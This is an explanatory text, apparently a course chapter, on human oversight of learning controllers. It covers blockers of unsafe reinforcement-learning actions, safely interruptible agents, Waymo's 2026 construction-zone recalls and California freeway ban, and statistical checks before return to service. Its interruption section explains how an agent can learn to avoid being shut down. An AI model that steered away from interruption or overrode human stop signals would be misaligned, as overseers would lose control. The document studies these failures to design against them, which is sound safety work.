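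The researchers then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting labels. Retraining on the corrected data cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. An attendant who brakes for no reason adds the same kind of wrong label to the bus's data, so someone should review interventions before engineers train the controller on them.

The blocker performed worse because the agent, as it learned, reached situations in the game that the blocker had not trained on. A runtime monitor can have the same problem after engineers retrain the controller it watches, so they should retest the monitor with every new version of the controller.

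Penalties without a blocker did not make the agents safe. In Pong, an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone kept returning to it. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and 30 percent. When the researchers switched off learning and random choices, the agent stopped returning to the zone. This suggests that the agent had been forgetting what it learned, and that a controller should not keep learning unsupervised once it is back in service.

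The human labour depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each dangerous one, and $N$ the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs, the total time is

$$C = t\,\rho\,N.$$

For Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and 120 examples were needed, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the method would not scale to more complex games, some of which would need a year or more of watching.

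Examples of failure accumulate even more slowly when a competent controller is on the road. If a bus does something dangerous once every 10,000 hours, collecting 120 examples takes 1.2 million hours of driving, or four years for a fleet of 100 buses that each run 3,000 hours a year. This is another reason to search for failures in simulation, as Uesato and colleagues did.

### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

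The penalties in the Atari games were fair, because the agent's own choice caused each intervention. But people also interrupt machines for unrelated reasons. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing. Although the reward is correct, these interruptions lower the average for carrying to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

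Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target. If the step earned a reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{next}}),$$

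where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and $a'_{\text{next}}$ is the action that actually follows. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses whatever the robot does next, even if a person forces it.

Suppose that the robot makes one choice a day. It can sort boxes for 0.6, or go outside for nothing and then carry a box for 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going outside is worth 0.9 if nobody interrupts. If a person forces the robot to shut down on half of its trips, and shutting down is worth 0, the two algorithms reach different values:

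- Q-learning still values going outside at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the robot goes.
- Sarsa values it at $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.45$, so the robot stays inside.

Q-learning gives the right answer only if the data show the interruption as a change in the robot's own action. If the log instead records that the robot carried a box and earned nothing, Q-learning also learns that carrying is worth 0.5, and the robot stays inside. Engineers who retrain a controller from its logs therefore need to record both the command the controller proposed and the one the machine carried out.

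Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own choices eventually become as good as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa gains it with a simple change.

Those conditions are hard to meet on a road. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, but a bus cannot return to normal after a fatal crash. The robot also has to keep trying every action, including the dangerous ones, in every state, so the stop button cannot always work while the robot is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button fails at step $t$ with probability $c/\ln t$, where the engineers choose $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the button still fails 7 percent of the time after a million steps, or about 14 hours of driving for the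 bus. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to explore.

Ignoring interruptions is also the wrong aim when the controller caused them. If the attendant always stops the bus before it hits the wall, the controller gets no training data from a crash and may never learn that its steering was dangerous. Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks had a similar problem when they learned only from the backup's replacement commands. The attendant should therefore record why she intervened, so that engineers can penalise dangerous commands in training without penalising the controller when she stopped the bus to let an ambulance through.

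### Construction zones on the freeway

An attendant can stop one bus, but when thousands of cars run the same faulty software, somebody has to restrict the whole fleet. Waymo did this several times in 2026. The events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), begin in April, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. A passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up in a construction zone that month and that police had chased it.

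Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. According to the recall filing, cars entered construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every driverless car had the update, which was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance possible for cars that still entered a zone.

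Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. We can't tell whether the June update lowered the error rate. The 11 incidents in 40 days look similar to the 13 entries that the June filing lists over 38 days in spring, but Waymo had since added freeway service in Austin, and it has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly.

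Two incidents in November led to a ban. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold back traffic while somebody clears debris or an accident ahead. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

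California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. It later filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes but had not finished the remedy by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The ban was still in force when SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reported on it after the recall.

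A second recall in November concerned police who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that on 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

Police signals and traffic breaks are overrides by people who have no access to the car's controls. The car's perception has to detect the order, so the override depends on the software it is meant to correct. As with an attendant's override, the car should not move again without consent, and losing sight of the officer should not count as consent.

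### A school-bus fault and its remedy

Another fault in Waymo's cars began with a software update released on 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a function that kept them from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Neither the anti-blocking function nor the prediction function had caused this before the update.

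Waymo installed the release across much of its fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring found what the company now considers the first case, on 22 September. The federal investigation, however, began with a media report of a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same date. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car first stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

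The school district in Austin listed 19 violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a recording of one, in which a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Police and school districts observe only some of the places where the cars drive, but they can recognise violations that the cars don't report because the company's software wrongly classifies them as normal driving.

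Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so by then it had covered roughly 15 million miles since mid-September with at least some cars running the faulty release. A shared fault reaches many streets before anyone understands it. The correction can then reach every car in 12 days, while a company with thousands of human drivers would struggle to change a habit that quickly.

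The correction may not have been enough. BGR reports that the Austin district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined their causes, which may differ. In the Austin case of January 2026, for example, the car moved after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer, and better prediction of the bus's movements would not have prevented that.

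### What California can order

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules, and it used this power sparingly. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily instead of shutting down the service. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the new rules also let the DMV cut the number of cars, exclude certain areas, types of road or weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a person on board.

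The freeway ban shows the advantage of these targeted restrictions. The DMV removed freeways, where the fault was most dangerous, from the cars' operational design domain, while Waymo continued to provide over half a million trips a week on other streets. A regulator that can only close a whole service may wait longer before it acts. To have a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

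Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company has two minutes after receiving the order to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter. This seems better suited to a large emergency than dealing with cars one at a time, because one order can cover the whole fleet. But the order reaches the cars only if their data connection works, and a car may still need time to get out of blocked streets.

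Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override in the car. A 30-second wait is acceptable when a stationary car is blocking a fire hydrant but too long when a car is rolling towards a fire hose. If ten firefighters call at once, the company needs ten free people to answer them all in time, so staff for these calls should not also have to handle the cars' routine requests. Some of the new rules applied immediately, and the DMV is phasing in the rest.

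The new reports may still miss faults like the construction-zone entries. Companies must report crashes, and also stops after which a person has to retrieve or drive the car. Neither requirement covers a car that drives through a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck. The DMV may learn of it only if a police officer issues a notice, which the company must pass on within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury.

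### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo points out that its cars caused no collisions or injuries in the recent freeway closures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. Waymo also claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. In late 2025, it put those figures at 91 and 80 percent, and also claimed 92 percent fewer accidents involving pedestrians.

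These comparisons come from Waymo itself, but they deserve weight because banning a car that crashes much less often than people do would lead to more deaths. An independent count by the California State Assembly also gives reason not to exaggerate the danger so far. In the reports that all companies with automated vehicles have made to NHTSA since 2021, it found two deaths and 218 injury crashes, only seven of which were serious. But these figures do not compare the cars with human drivers on the same roads.

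A good average can also hide a dangerous fault that all the cars share. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over the same distance in which Waymo's cars have five, a reduction of 95 percent. If a fault in construction zones then caused five more, the reduction would still be 90 percent, even though the cars' serious crashes had doubled and road workers would bear most of the new risk. Waymo's average is therefore a reason to let its cars keep driving on city streets, but it is weak evidence that they can handle a closed freeway lane.

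The lack of collisions in closed lanes is also weak evidence. If the 11 incidents in the autumn were independent, they are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24 percent per entry at the 95 percent confidence level. That is far too high where people work on foot.

### Evidence before a return to service

Before a corrected controller returns to the road, the engineers should be able to reproduce the original failure. They can replay the recorded sensor data through the old software, confirm that it makes the same mistake, and check that the new version does not. If the old software does not fail in the replay, they have probably not found the cause. They should then vary the scene, for example by moving traffic cones or changing the light, because a retrained network may have learned only the recorded cases.

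Developers also have to repeat the tests that the controller passed before. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to predictions that affected a function nobody had meant to alter. A correction for construction zones could make a car brake too hard for harmless cones. The repeated tests should cover the monitor, the backup controller and the handover to a person, since each may work differently with a new controller.

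Road tests should count encounters with the problem rather than miles. Let $p$ be the share of closures that the old software got wrong. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the new version errs less than a $k$th as often takes about

$$n = \frac{3k}{p}$$

encounters without an error. If the old software entered one closure in 200 and the goal is a tenfold improvement, that means 6,000 closures. Fifty test cars that each pass four closures a night could do this in 30 nights, with a safety driver ready to take over. If they make one mistake, the number rises to about 9,500. Waymo's filing of July 2026 gives no count of this kind, and the company began returning its cars to freeways nine days after it started installing the new software.

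A driver who takes over early may prevent an error or interrupt a car that was about to stop on its own. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation to see what the car would have done, but if the result is unclear, they should count the takeover as an error.

A low number of reported errors is convincing only if the company detects most of them. Two separate sources can provide an estimate. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 30 cases of cars passing stopped school buses, cameras on the buses record 20, and 12 cases appear in both sets. The company then found 12 of the 20 cases on camera, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all cases, there were about

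$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

in total. Together the two sources found 38, so both missed about 12. The estimate will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious cases, but it is still better than relying on the company's own count. It also gives regulators a reason to collect reports from schools, police and road crews even when a company monitors its fleet closely.

The company should start by returning a few cars to service, and decide beforehand which results would make it withdraw them. Suppose the engineers are 90 percent sure that a correction works. They expect an average of 0.5 errors in the first month if it does, and five if it does not. If errors occur independently, two errors in that month would mean an 11 percent chance that the correction has failed. Three would raise the chance to 55 percent, and four to 93 percent.

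A sensible limit would be lower than three, because continuing by mistake could kill someone, which is worse than delaying the service unnecessarily. Three cars that enter the same closure should count as one error, since they probably share a cause. Even with errors counted this way, a company with such a limit would have stopped freeway driving before the eighth incident.
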